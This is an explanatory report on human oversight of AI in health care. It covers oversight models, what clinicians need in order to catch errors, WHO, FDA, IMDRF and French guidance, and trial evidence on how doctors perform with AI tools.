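# Human oversight of AI in health systems: what guidance asks at each stage and what happens without enforcement

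## What human oversight and non-binding guidance mean in health care

Hospitals, clinics, insurers and public health agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to look for disease on scans, estimate which patients will get worse, draft clinical notes and sort insurance claims. Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, check, override or stop such a system and that make people answerable for its use. The World Health Organization and many national bodies ask health services to have these arrangements, mostly in non-binding guidance.

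Definitions of human oversight differ in scope. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically someone with authority to influence what the system does, and excludes performance monitoring and engineering decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy authority for EU institutions, concentrates in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) on supervision in real time, when someone can still step in before an output takes effect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight more broadly, as deliberate work that an organisation assigns to particular people, often several at different levels, and measures it by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe. This broader definition fits health care better because a doctor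 can reject bad results but usually can't repair the system that keeps producing them.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

For example, an AI tool might analyse CT scans of the head and flag a suspected stroke, the sudden blockage or bursting of a blood vessel in the brain.

With a human in the loop, a person reviews or approves each output before it takes effect. The tool marks a scan, a radiologist reads the images, and the stroke team gets an alert only after she agrees. With a human on the loop, the tool pages the stroke team directly. Someone monitors the alerts and can cancel one or switch the tool off, but doesn't review every scan. With a human in command, the hospital's managers and senior doctors decide whether to use the tool, for which patients, how suspicious a scan must look to trigger an alert, and when to stop using the tool.

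The European Commission's 2019 *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* list all three as ways to secure oversight. The Spanish government's open data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), adds a fourth, the human out of the loop, where a system runs with no direct human intervention. The portal gives a building's climate control as an example and describes the arrangement as problematic wherever AI influences sensitive decisions.

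Stroke patients need treatment quickly, and reviewing every scan takes time. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) concede in *AI and Human Oversight* that human review can slow urgent medical decisions. They propose matching the form of oversight to the risk, with a human in the loop where risk is medium or high and a human on the loop where it is low. The stroke tool doesn't fit this scheme neatly because it is both high-risk and urgent. A hospital could reasonably let the alert go out unreviewed, since a false alarm means a wasted trip for the team, but still require a doctor to read the scan before anyone gives a clot-dissolving drug. The tool would then have a human on the loop for the alert and a human in the loop for the treatment, with the hospital in command of both.

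According to datos.gob.es, paying people to check an AI system becomes harder to justify as the system gets more accurate. But a tool that is right 99 per cent of the time still gives 100 wrong results in 10,000 scans, and some of those will be missed strokes.

### The life cycle and the people who can intervene in it

Different people control an AI system at different stages. The developer (the "provider" in EU law) is the organisation that builds and supplies the system. The deployer is the hospital, clinic, insurer or public agency that uses it.

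| Stage | A decision about the stroke tool | Who can exercise oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Design | What the tool should detect, who receives the alert, whether anyone can cancel it | Developer, with the clinicians and patients it consults |
| Development | Which scans to train on, and who labels them | Developer; an ethics committee where the work counts as research on patients or their data |
| Testing | Whether the tool works on scans from other hospitals and on new patients | Developer and ethics committee; regulator, if the tool is a medical device |
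| Adoption | Whether to buy it, and whether it works on the hospital's own patients (local validation) | Deployer |
| Use | Whether this flag, on this scan, is right | Clinician; patient, by asking questions or objecting |
| Monitoring | Whether accuracy has slipped as patients, scanners or practice change (performance drift) | Deployer and developer; regulator, for devices |
| Updating | Whether a new version needs fresh testing | Developer and deployer; regulator, for devices |
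| Withdrawal | When to suspend the tool or retire it | Deployer, developer or regulator |

A public health agency can appear in several rows. It is a deployer when it runs its own system, for instance to look for outbreaks in laboratory reports. In that case, there may be no clinician to review the output before it affects people.

Early decisions limit what anyone can do later. The developer of a stroke-detection tool sets its alert threshold, and a lower threshold catches more strokes but raises more false alarms. Radiologists can dismiss those alarms one at a time but cannot change the threshold. Testing matters for a similar reason. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, stress that high accuracy on past records does not establish that a tool helps with diagnosis. They want independent testing at other sites and on new patients, then studies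 of how staff use the tool and how it affects patients, and monitoring once it is in service.

Gaube and colleagues sort the later work into layers. Their worked example, which is close to the stroke tool, is software that highlights suspicious regions on a head CT and gives a probability of bleeding. In the real-time layer, a radiologist spots a wrong result and overrides it. In the systemic layer, a clinical safety officer notices a pattern of such errors, a governance committee restricts the tool to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead may suspend it for the affected uses and report the problem to the vendor. A compliance layer enforces regulations and contracts. One person can hold two roles, as when the radiologist both uses the tool and reports its errors upwards.

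The arrangement depends on people passing information along. When the same researchers applied their template to a hiring system, writing down who did what revealed a risk that neither of two formally appointed overseers would end up responsible. The same could easily happen with a radiologist and a safety officer. The template has been tried on paper in four fields, including medical diagnostics. Those exercises clarified roles but provide no evidence that the template reduces harm to patients.

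Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* that the clinician's part differs between image analysis, decision support and ambient tools. A radiologist can compare a stroke flag with the image it came from. A doctor who receives a risk score that combines dozens of entries in a patient's record has nothing so direct to compare it with. An ambient scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor who signs it has to check against her memory of the conversation.

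Patients have the fewest controls. They can ask whether AI played a part in a decision and ask for a person to review it, but only if someone has told them that AI may have been used. The EDPS holds that deployers must explain a decision clearly enough for the person affected to understand and challenge it.

### What an overseer needs

Suppose the tool misses a bleed on a head CT. To catch the error, a doctor needs information, including the images and some knowledge of where the tool tends to fail. She also needs the competence to read the scan and recognise such a failure, and time to look before the patient moves on. Finally, she needs the authority to override the result, with a working means of doing so and no punishment for using it. Having more of one doesn't make up for lacking another. An expert with three seconds per scan will miss the bleed, and so will a trainee who has an hour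 but can't read the images. A clinic that bought the tool because it has no radiologist cannot supply the competence, whatever its policy requires.

Sterz and colleagues draw a similar list from philosophy. They argue that a person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it (causal power), she knows about the risk and the action (epistemic access), she can carry the action through (self-control), and she wants to (fitting intentions). Epistemic access covers both information and competence. Someone who can only observe lacks causal power, as does someone who has only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. Self-control can fail when, for example, the job is so dull that any normal person's mind wanders.

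Real cases tend to lack several conditions at once. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined how much help each person got. Formally, an adviser supervised every decision and had the authority to change the result. But according to the EDPS, advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and the system presented its results in a way that made them hard to judge. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes.

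One medical case in the same paper is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe or incorrect. Its suppliers relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but according to the EDPS, many oncologists lacked the time, the tools or the understanding of the system to challenge it with confidence. In another case from the paper, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set school grades in 2020. Its external advisory group was competent but had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, and about 40 per cent of students received grades below their teachers' predictions.

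Human overseers also need fitting intentions. Information, competence, time and authority may not be enough if the organisation rewards something other than careful review. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax records against welfare claims and issued debt notices automatically. The EDPS writes that staff could have overridden the notices and understood them well enough to do so, but management pressed for volume, and many employees processed notices without proper review. A hospital puts its radiologists under the same kind of pressure if it counts the scans they read per hour but not the errors they catch.

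Oversight in name only can be worse than none, because the nominal overseer still takes the blame. Kandikatla and Radeljić call this a "moral crumple zone". Like the part of a car that absorbs a collision, the clinician, and sometimes the patient, absorbs responsibility for a failure that began inside an opaque system. Omeljančiuk and colleagues conclude, on ethical grounds rather than from evidence about outcomes, that clinicians must keep real decision-making authority and that nobody should force automation on them. Their argument rests on the same objection to holding people responsible for what they could not control.

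### Guidance and law

Soft law means principles, guidance and standards that state expectations but carry no legal sanction of their own. Binding law consists of statutes and regulations that a public authority or a court can enforce. Wording does not reliably distinguish the two, since "a clinician must review the output" could appear in either.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. It covers software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient. One of its examples is a program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a proposed summary that "should be reviewed, revised, and finalized by an HCP" (health care professional). FDA explains in the same document that "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement. If radiologists at a hospital sign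 these summaries unread, the hospital has disregarded advice, and FDA cannot penalise it on the basis of that sentence.

Unlike the guidance, the statute behind it, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, is legally binding. It excludes decision support software from device regulation only if, among other conditions, the software is intended to let health care professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on it. Software that conceals this basis is regulated as a device, and its developer faces legal requirements that can include FDA clearance or approval before sale. The developer therefore has to make review possible, but the provision does not require doctors to do the reviewing.

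Europe has the same contrast. The Commission's guidelines come with a self-assessment checklist, while Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them.

One advantage of guidance is that agencies can revise it quickly. FDA issued one version of its decision support document on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January. The statutory test dates from December 2016, and only Congress can change it. Hospitals and developers therefore get up-to-date advice from guidance, but an agency can also drop that advice within a month.

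### Software that no regulator reviews before use

Medical device software is software regulated as a device because of its intended medical purpose. Much health AI has no such purpose. Programs that schedule appointments, code bills or only draft notes are not intended to diagnose or treat anyone, even though their mistakes might affect care.

Other software plainly does support diagnosis or treatment and is still not a device in the United States. FDA traces this to the 21st Century Cures Act, which took certain decision support software out of the legal definition. The software must meet four criteria together:

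- it does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor;
- it displays, analyses or prints medical information;
- it supports or provides recommendations to a health professional;
- it enables that professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently.

The stroke tool analyses an image, so it remains a device. Small changes to a product can determine whether FDA enforces device rules against it. FDA does not intend to enforce them against the program that drafts a summary from a radiologist's written findings, but it would oversee the same program as a device if it analysed the scan itself. FDA also does not intend to enforce the rules against software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test,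 but this does not extend to a version that predicts an event within the next 24 hours. FDA is using enforcement discretion in these examples. It reads the statute as exempting software that supports a decision, not software that gives a single specific answer, but it chooses not to act where only one answer makes clinical sense and the software meets the other criteria.

No device regulator examines the evidence for software that falls outside device regulation before a hospital switches it on, so any checking beforehand is left to the developer and the deployer. After that, the safeguard under the law is the clinician, whose ability to review the basis of a recommendation is part of the justification for leaving the regulator out. But the statutory test concerns what the developer intended the software to make possible, not whether a doctor on a busy ward has time to look or is prone to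 automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led her to reject it.

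## What the World Health Organization and other bodies ask for

The World Health Organization (WHO) has issued three main documents on AI in health care: ethics guidance in 2021, regulatory considerations in 2023, and guidance in January 2024 on large multi-modal models, the type of system behind general-purpose chatbots. BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health* dates the third document to 2025. None of the three is binding on governments, companies or hospitals.

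The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for information and communications technology, set up a joint expert group with WHO and published its own editions of the 2021 guidance and the regulatory considerations. ITU labels both "informative", meaning they contain none of the mandatory provisions found in its formal Recommendations.

### Who stays in control

WHO's 2021 guidance, also available as ITU's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022), draws on the views of 20 experts in fields such as medicine, law, human rights and technology. The experts settled on six principles: protect autonomy; promote well-being, safety and the public interest; make AI transparent and understandable; foster responsibility and accountability; ensure inclusiveness and equity; and keep AI responsive and sustainable. Oversight comes up under most of these, chiefly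 autonomy and responsibility.

On autonomy, the experts write that "humans should remain in full control of health-care systems and medical decisions". This is a broad recommendation, because control of a health-care system includes deciding whether it uses AI at all, which is what human in command means. The experts let oversight vary with risk as long as it is always "meaningful". They define that as effective, transparent monitoring of human values and moral considerations, which would be hard to translate into specific job duties.

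Their practical suggestions are more useful. People can decide whether to use AI for a particular decision and how much discretion to keep. Developers can build systems that rank several options, so that a doctor can choose from, for example, three drugs listed in order of preference. Ranking doesn't help with the stroke tool, which either flags a scan or doesn't. The aim is for clinicians to be able to override the system and for people to be able to withdraw any independence they gave it.

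Full control is in tension with a later chapter of the 2021 guidance, where the experts accept that handing certain narrow decisions to AI "may be entirely justified" if strong clinical evidence shows that it outperforms people at the task. They point out that leaving such decisions to people could cause avoidable illness and death with no offsetting benefit. The two passages are compatible if control means choosing what to delegate and being able to take it back, but not if it means that a doctor makes every decision. WHO doesn't say which it means, so a hospital that lets the stroke tool page the team without review and critics of that practice could both cite the guidance.

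WHO also leaves open whether a doctor's judgment or an AI system's output should prevail when the two conflict. A doctor who ignores the system gets little value from it, while one who defers to it may lose authority and become less accountable. The experts note that there are no clear rules for deciding which is right and that nobody can change an algorithm's output by reasoning with it. They suggest that a full account of how the model reached its answer may matter less to a doctor than knowing how the system was validated and whether the patient falls within the range where it is reliable.

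The experts argue against holding clinicians solely accountable for an AI system's errors, because clinicians don't control the system, may not understand how it turns data into decisions, and may be using it only because the hospital chose it. But the experts don't want to excuse clinicians entirely, because that would encourage them to rubber-stamp the output. When a whole health system adopts a tool, accountability may rest with the institution that selected, validated and deployed it.

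The experts also suggest a model of collective responsibility to keep the parties from shifting blame to one another. It would hold all of them responsible, whatever they intended or could control. That may encourage care, but the objection to moral crumple zones applies here too, because a clinician could be held responsible for a fault she could not have prevented.

In a few places, the wording is stronger than "should". In its advice to health ministries, WHO writes that AI "must be rigorously tested, monitored and evaluated", and elsewhere that it "must be possible to audit" an AI technology. These are still requests, and WHO describes its practical advice as only a starting point for discussion.

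WHO asked Privacy International, a privacy campaign group, to review the guidance. *Our analysis of the WHO report on Ethics and Governance* calls it thorough but wants WHO to do more to challenge the assumption that AI will necessarily bring benefits. This seems a little harsh, because WHO tells ministries to use AI only where it is necessary and appropriate, to assess its impact before deciding, and not to let it draw money away from proven treatments that lack funding.

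### Human warranty

The 2021 guidance offers "human warranty" as a way to assure responsibility. Clinicians and patients evaluate an AI system while developers are building it and again once it is in service, at points of human supervision "upstream and downstream of the algorithm". As WHO describes it, the process works roughly like this:

1. Professionals, patients and designers discuss the system and identify the critical points at which people should supervise it.
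2. Upstream, clinicians and patients evaluate the system during development. For the stroke tool, radiologists might check the labels on the training scans, and stroke survivors might say how many false alarms they would accept to catch one more stroke.
3. Downstream, they evaluate it in use. A group might reread a sample of scans to look for strokes that the tool missed.
4. A regulator or another supervisory authority validates the work.

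The purpose of human warranty is to keep the algorithm medically effective, open to questioning and ethically responsible as it develops. It therefore means that people supervise the system, but nobody is required to approve each output.

The idea of *garantie humaine* came from Ethik IA, a French initiative founded by David Gruson. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Vers une intelligence artificielle éthique et certifiée*, Ethik IA had promoted it since 2017, and France's national ethics committee recognised it in opinions 129 and 130. When Gruson appeared before the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the member who introduced him described Ethik IA's aim as guaranteeing a human eye on health algorithms, a third way between overprotection and deregulation. Gruson was also an observer with WHO's expert group, which probably helps explain how the phrase reached a global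 document.

The 2021 guidance cites France's revision of its bioethics law as an example. According to WHO, the revision's human warranty standards require patients and clinicians to evaluate AI at critical points in its development and deployment. WHO dates this text to 2019, when it was still a bill. The law France enacted on 2 August 2021 is narrower.

The bill's article on AI changed as it went through parliament. The abstract of an interview with Gruson, *Vers la régulation de l'intelligence artificielle par la garantie humaine*, describes article 11 as covering both information for the patient and human intervention in how the AI works. In June 2020, the bill's rapporteur, Berta (2020), proposed a version centred on informing the patient beforehand and keeping the algorithm's actions and data traceable, in *Amendement No 1469*. A committee adopted the amendment.

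The enacted version, article 17 of the law, added article L. 4001-3 to the Public Health Code. *Quelle responsabilité pour le médecin*, in Le Quotidien du Médecin, sets out the main duties. Health professionals who decide to use a medical device containing AI must inform the patient. Professionals must also know that AI is in use and have access to the patient's data and the results. Designers must make sure that users can get an explanation of how the algorithm works.

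These duties give doctors some of the information they need to oversee the system, but don't require them to review its output. They also don't require anyone to choose supervision points or involve patients in evaluating the algorithm. A lawyer quoted in the newspaper says the law is meant to keep people in control of the machine and at the heart of the decision. The duties require much less than that, and WHO's summary makes French law seem stricter than it is.

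The fuller version of human warranty exists in France as a certification scheme. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports in *Lancement du premier label européen de conformité en garantie humaine de l'IA* that Ethik IA and AP-HP, Paris's public hospital system, launched a label for compliance with the principle. Human warranty panels bring together suppliers, users and patient representatives to review case files after the event. *Le principe de garantie humaine du numérique en santé*, a French thesis, judges the principle necessary but not sufficient. That seems right, because a panel could discover that the stroke tool keeps missing small bleeds and correct it, but too late to help the patients whose files it reviewed.

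### Eighteen things to consider

WHO published its regulatory considerations on 19 October 2023. Covington's *WHO publishes regulatory considerations on AI for health* (2023) describes them as a resource, not guidance or policy, and ITU's *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2022) carries the same disclaimer. According to WHO's *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health*, a joint expert group assigned the work to a working group of regulators, policymakers, academics and people from industry.

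The working group covers six areas: documentation and transparency; risk management across the life cycle; intended use and validation; data quality; privacy and data protection; and engagement and collaboration. It condenses them into 18 recommendations, each beginning with "Consider", so a developer who considers testing a tool on independent data but decides against it has technically followed the recommendation.

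In its 18 recommendations, the group never asks for a person to check, override or stop an AI system's output. It comes closest in a passing reference to "the level of human intervention", one of the extra matters it says regulators may weigh when medical software uses AI. It contributes to oversight mainly by asking developers to consider telling users, among other things, what the system is for and which patients supplied the training data. A radiologist who knows that a stroke tool was trained mostly on older patients has a reason to check its output more carefully when the patient is 30.

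The working group also wants scrutiny to increase with risk. It uses a scale from I (lowest risk) to IV (highest), borrowed from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. The category depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's information matters to the decision. For a critical condition, software that informs clinical management falls in category II, software that drives management in III, and software that diagnoses or treats the condition in IV. The stroke tool would probably be in category III, because it determines whom the team sees first but leaves the diagnosis to a doctor.

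The group suggests that regulators could initially authorise some riskier systems only for "AI-ready" institutions, which are certified as monitoring their systems stringently and having a back-up if the algorithm fails. This comes closer to testing whether a hospital can oversee AI than anything in the 18 recommendations.

The discussion is often worded more firmly than the recommendations it supports. The group writes that manufacturers "should be obliged" to carry out post-market surveillance and that regulators "must be notified" of reportable incidents. Some of these statements describe duties that device companies already have.

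The working group also warns that evidence may not transfer between rich and poor countries. In high-income countries, AI usually assists a specialist, while in low- and middle-income countries it may be used because no specialist is available. A study in which radiologists corrected the stroke tool's mistakes would provide little evidence of its safety in a clinic without a radiologist.

### Models that nobody built for one medical task

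On 18 January 2024, WHO issued guidance on large multi-modal models, which accept one or more kinds of input, such as text and images, and can produce output of other kinds. Baker McKenzie's *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance* (2024) notes that WHO gives governments the primary responsibility for setting standards. MLO's *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models* reports more than 40 recommendations "for consideration by" governments, technology companies and health care providers. The recommendations to governments in UN Innovation Network's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* use "should", so WHO is recommending actions for them to consider.

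WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) describes three stages. A developer trains the general model, a provider uses it to offer a health service or application, and a deployer puts that service or application into use. (EU law defines "provider" differently.) For example, a hospital might buy an ambient scribe from a small company that built it on a much larger company's model. Decisions at each stage affect everyone at later stages, and the hospital may have no contact with the people who trained the model. WHO therefore gives developers and providers continuing responsibilities during deployment, alongside those of the deployer.

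WHO recommends that governments fund or provide computing power and public datasets, and require developers to follow ethical principles in return for access. It also wants governments to use laws, policies and regulations to control the models used in health care, whatever the technology's risk or benefit. WHO accepts that voluntary promises by companies could reduce several risks in the short term but says they are no substitute for government oversight.

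These models make it harder to say who the human overseer is. WHO lists automation bias and loss of skill among the risks when doctors use a model for diagnosis, and both make doctors less able to catch its errors. For patients who use one to look into their own symptoms, WHO warns of false statements, less contact with clinicians and care delivered outside the health system. A patient using a chatbot at home has no clinician to check its answers. She may be the only person who sees them, and she is usually less able than a clinician to tell when they are wrong.

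### The OECD and national governments

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted its principles on AI in May 2019. WHO's 2021 guidance describes them as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. They apply to AI in general and are not legally binding, but they carry a political commitment. The G20 governments based their own principles on them a month later. WHO adds that earlier OECD recommendations, such as those on privacy, helped governments design national laws.

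National documents vary more in purpose. In January 2019, Singapore released Asia's first model framework for AI governance. It is general guidance, supported by an advisory council and a programme that certifies companies and developers. In the same year, the United Kingdom's National Health Service (NHS) published a code of conduct with ten principles for data-based health technology. A later buyer's guide from the NHS AI Lab lists ten questions for organisations considering buying an AI product, covering the problem they want to solve, the product itself, implementation, and procurement and delivery. Asking these questions before purchase is useful because a hospital has more influence over a vendor before it signs the contract than afterwards.

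In the United States, the FDA's decision support guidance addresses the narrower question of which software counts as a medical device. The WHO and ITU working group recommends the Australian government's five-step model for engaging with stakeholders as a starting point for regulators who need to talk to AI developers. The model sets no standard for a doctor's review.

### What the documents ask at each stage

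The table gives one or two of the more concrete requests for each stage.

| Stage | Request | Who should act | Document and legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Define who will use the system, for what, and who is responsible for what | Developers | WHO's 2021 guidance: non-binding |
| Development | Consider recording the choice of training data and any departure from the plan | Developers | Regulatory considerations: non-binding; WHO and ITU do not class them as guidance |
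| Testing | Test the system in the settings where people will use it | Developers, with independent oversight | WHO's 2021 guidance: non-binding |
| Testing | Consider testing on independent data that represent the intended patients | Developers | Regulatory considerations: non-binding |
| Adoption | Assess the impact first, and use AI only if it is necessary and appropriate | Health ministries | WHO's 2021 guidance: non-binding |
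| Adoption | Answer ten questions before buying | NHS organisations | UK buyer's guide: non-binding |
| Use | Keep people in full control, with clinicians able to override the system | Health systems and developers | WHO's 2021 guidance: non-binding |
| Use | Inform the patient that AI is in use | Health professionals | French Public Health Code: binding law |
| Monitoring | Consider watching high-risk systems more closely after deployment | Manufacturers and regulators | Regulatory considerations: non-binding |
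| Updating | Decide who updates the system and how often, and check each change | Developers | WHO's 2021 guidance: non-binding |
| Withdrawal | Have a process for dealing with a system that fails, which may mean ending its use | Institutions | WHO's 2021 guidance: non-binding |
| All stages | Use laws and policies to govern large multi-modal models in health care | Governments | WHO's guidance on multi-modal models: non-binding |
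| All stages | Follow general principles for AI | Governments that adopted them | OECD principles: non-binding, with a political commitment |

### How much review is enough

Across its documents, the WHO asks developers to state what a system is for, test it on people like those it will serve, and keep monitoring it once it is in use. It also says that oversight should begin long before a doctor sees a result.

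WHO's 2021 guidance and the working group on regulation differ on how AI tools should be tested. In the guidance, WHO tells ministries that AI technologies "should be tested prospectively in randomized trials" rather than against existing laboratory datasets. The working group still considers randomised trials the gold standard but thinks they may be appropriate mainly for the highest-risk tools, with other prospective studies for the rest. The working group's position is easier to follow, because trials are slow and expensive and developers change their software often. A ministry that took the 2021 wording literally would have to require trials even for low-risk software, such as a tool that sorts appointment letters.

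The larger difference is between reviewing each case and supervising the system. In the FDA's example of a radiology summary, a person reviews each summary. Human warranty has a group examine the system at chosen points, and the regulatory considerations rely on validation and surveillance. A hospital could let the stroke tool page the team directly, have a panel reread a sample of scans every three months and reasonably claim to practise human warranty, even though nobody reviewed the alerts before they went out. WHO also asks that clinicians be able to override AI, but that doesn't ensure that they review each alert.

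WHO gives no numerical standard for adequate review in any of these documents. It doesn't specify how long a radiologist should spend on a flagged scan, what share of outputs a panel should sample, how much training a reviewer needs or what error rate should lead a hospital to switch the tool off. The key words are "meaningful", "effective" and "appropriate", and nobody has said how to measure them.

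There are reasons for WHO not to set figures for oversight itself. Its guidance is for every country and every kind of tool, and it points out that a system whose risks outweigh its benefits in a rich country may be worth using where there are too few health workers. A fixed number of minutes per scan would be wrong in most places. But WHO could have asked each hospital to set and publish its own figures. It comes close by asking institutions to publish how they chose a system, how they will evaluate it and what its limits are. Without figures, a hospital where a radiologist reads every flagged scan and a hospital where a panel looks at 20 files a year can both call their oversight meaningful, and a patient has no way to show that either is wrong.

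## Oversight during design and testing

A radiologist can cancel a stroke alert only if the developer built a way to cancel it. The *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) covers such design choices. It is a draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), whose risk scale WHO borrowed. IMDRF wrote it for device manufacturers and describes it as neither regulation nor guidance. Much of the advice is worded as "it is important for manufacturers to consider", which is barely firmer than WHO's 18 recommendations.

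### What developers can build in

The developer starts by stating what the system is for and who will use it. "Detects stroke on head CT" is too vague to test. If the statement reads "alerts the stroke team to a suspected stroke in adults, in hospitals where a radiologist reads the scan within 30 minutes", testers know which patients and staff to recruit, and staff at a clinic without a radiologist know the tool isn't meant for them. IMDRF also wants manufacturers to consider at this stage whether fixed rules would do instead of AI. A simpler model may be better where users have to understand how the system reaches its output.

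Clinicians can help choose the model's inputs, label the training data and spot bias. IMDRF counts patients and lay users among the people who exercise oversight, which is a good reason to consult them too. Future users often know things the developer doesn't. A stroke nurse might point out that the team's shared phone sits in a drawer during the morning handover, so an accurate alert at 8 a.m. would reach nobody.

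Developers also decide how much uncertainty a tool shows. A tool that displays only "stroke suspected" shows the radiologist the same thing whether the model's estimated probability is 55 or 98 per cent. IMDRF lists the failure to explain the probability of error among the risks of AI devices. A displayed probability is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 70 of every 100 scans marked "70 per cent" show a stroke. Some developers add a heatmap of the image regions that most influenced the result. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, found that researchers rarely check whether such explanations help clinicians understand the output and don't test calibration enough.

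IMDRF's draft covers the user's ability to override or reverse a recommendation and to interrupt automation. For the stroke tool, this could mean a button that cancels one page and a switch that stops all paging while the scanner keeps working. The developer also has to keep earlier versions of the software available so a hospital can return to one if an update goes wrong.

A useful log would record the scan, the model version, what the tool displayed and what the radiologist did next. Without the radiologist's response, a hospital can't tell whether its staff reject one alert in fifty or one in three. IMDRF asks manufacturers to keep training data and model versions traceable. Traceability helps an investigator connect a fault to a particular version, but it doesn't show whether anyone was checking the alerts.

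### Good Machine Learning Practice

IMDRF's finished advice is much shorter. IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) consists of ten principles. Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025), in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents*, call them practically identical to the ones that the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada presented in 2021. In brief, IMDRF asks developers to:

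1. understand the intended use and the clinical workflow, and draw on several disciplines throughout the product's life;
2. follow good software engineering, design and security practice, and record decisions with the reasons for them;
3. evaluate the device on data that represent the intended patients, for example in age, sex, ethnicity and location;
4. keep training data independent of test data;
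5. choose a sound reference standard, meaning the "right answers" against which they score the model;
6. choose a model that suits the available data and the intended use;
7. assess the human and the AI as a team, in the setting where people will use the device;
8. test the device under clinically relevant conditions;
9. give users clear information, including known limitations and performance for relevant subgroups;
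10. monitor the device in use and manage the risks of retraining it.

Several of these measures protect the overseer from misleading accuracy figures. If scans of the same patient are in both the training data and the test data, the model may score well partly because it was trained on that patient. If only one radiologist labelled the test scans, the test will count her mistakes as correct answers when the model repeats them.

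Both problems are harder to rule out with generative AI. IMDRF notes that a manufacturer may build its device on a general model that another company trained. WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) raises the related worry that such a model may answer a medical question correctly only because the question and its answer were in its training data. A manufacturer cannot easily rule this out if it cannot inspect those data.

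IMDRF describes the principles as a call to action for standards organisations and regulators. The FDA's web page *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* says they "can inform" development. None of the ten principles mentions an override, a stop function or a log of how users responded. A developer could follow all ten and still release a stroke tool whose alerts nobody can cancel, although a good test under principle 7 should expose the problem.

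### Why developers should test the human and the AI together

Principle 7 exists because a model's accuracy alone doesn't determine how well people make decisions with it. Suppose 100 patients with a stroke have a head CT. A radiologist working alone finds 85 of the strokes, and an AI tool alone flags 90. The tool flags 11 of the 15 she misses, and she finds 6 of the 10 it misses, so both miss the other 4. If she took the right answer every time they disagreed, she would find 96.

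Now suppose she uses the tool on a normal working day. It raises many false alarms and she has got used to dismissing them, so she accepts only 5 of the 11 flags that should change her mind. She also now reads unflagged scans quickly, and misses 5 of the 6 strokes in them that she would have found unaided. Her total is 85 + 5 − 5 = 85.

| Who decides | Strokes found out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 85 |
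| Tool alone | 90 |
| Radiologist with the tool, if she always took the right answer | 96 |
| Radiologist with the tool, as she works in practice | 85 |

The developer can truthfully advertise that the tool finds more strokes than a radiologist, even though the hospital that buys it gains nothing. If a better alert design led the radiologist to accept 9 of the 11 correct flags and lose only 2 of the 6, she would find 92 strokes with the same model. A test of the model alone would give 90 with either alert design.

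Developers can look for such problems through human-factors testing, in which people similar to the intended users carry out realistic tasks while testers watch for mistakes. IMDRF wants the assessment to cover users' skills, their understanding of the output and its limits, over-reliance, and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Testing with a dozen radiologists may be enough to reveal that the button for cancelling an alert is too close to the one for confirming it. A larger comparison is needed to find out whether the tool helps radiologists catch more strokes. Testers could have the same radiologists read scans with and without the tool, and include plenty of scans that the tool gets wrong.

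IMDRF warns that over-reliance can develop over time and may not show up in testing or early use. For example, a radiologist in her first week with the stroke tool is probably still checking its output.

### What tests with users have found

Some of the best evidence comes from endoscopy, where a doctor passes a camera through the gut and AI marks suspicious areas on the live video. The doctor has to notice the mark and act on it, so a trial measures how well the doctor and the AI perform together.

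Baydili and colleagues report that doctors in 12 English hospitals found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 56.6 per cent of colonoscopies with AI and 48.4 per cent without it. In a Spanish screening programme, AI helped doctors find more small growths of some types but made no difference to advanced ones, which they found in 34.8 per cent of procedures with AI and 34.6 per cent without. A pooled analysis of 28 randomised trials found that doctors using AI also removed more tissue that turned out not to be a tumour or a precursor of one.

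The benefit of AI at one hospital can be smaller at others. At a single centre, AI reduced the share of stomach tumours and precancerous growths that doctors missed from 27.3 to 6.1 per cent. In a later trial with 29,514 participants at 24 hospitals, doctors found such growths in 1.42 per cent of participants when they used AI and 1.25 per cent when they did not. The difference was not statistically significant, and the procedures took longer with AI.

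The results for classifying polyps are less encouraging. Experienced endoscopists were right 75.2 per cent of the time and the AI 71.6 per cent. Where the two agreed, accuracy was 78.1 per cent. Baydili and colleagues suggest that agreement may be more useful than either opinion alone. The result is weaker evidence for combining the two than it seems, because they probably agree more often on easy polyps, and the doctor still has to decide about the others.

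Better prediction may not help patients. WHO cites a randomised trial in which an AI system predicted sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, three hours earlier than in the comparison group. Deaths and length of hospital stay did not change.

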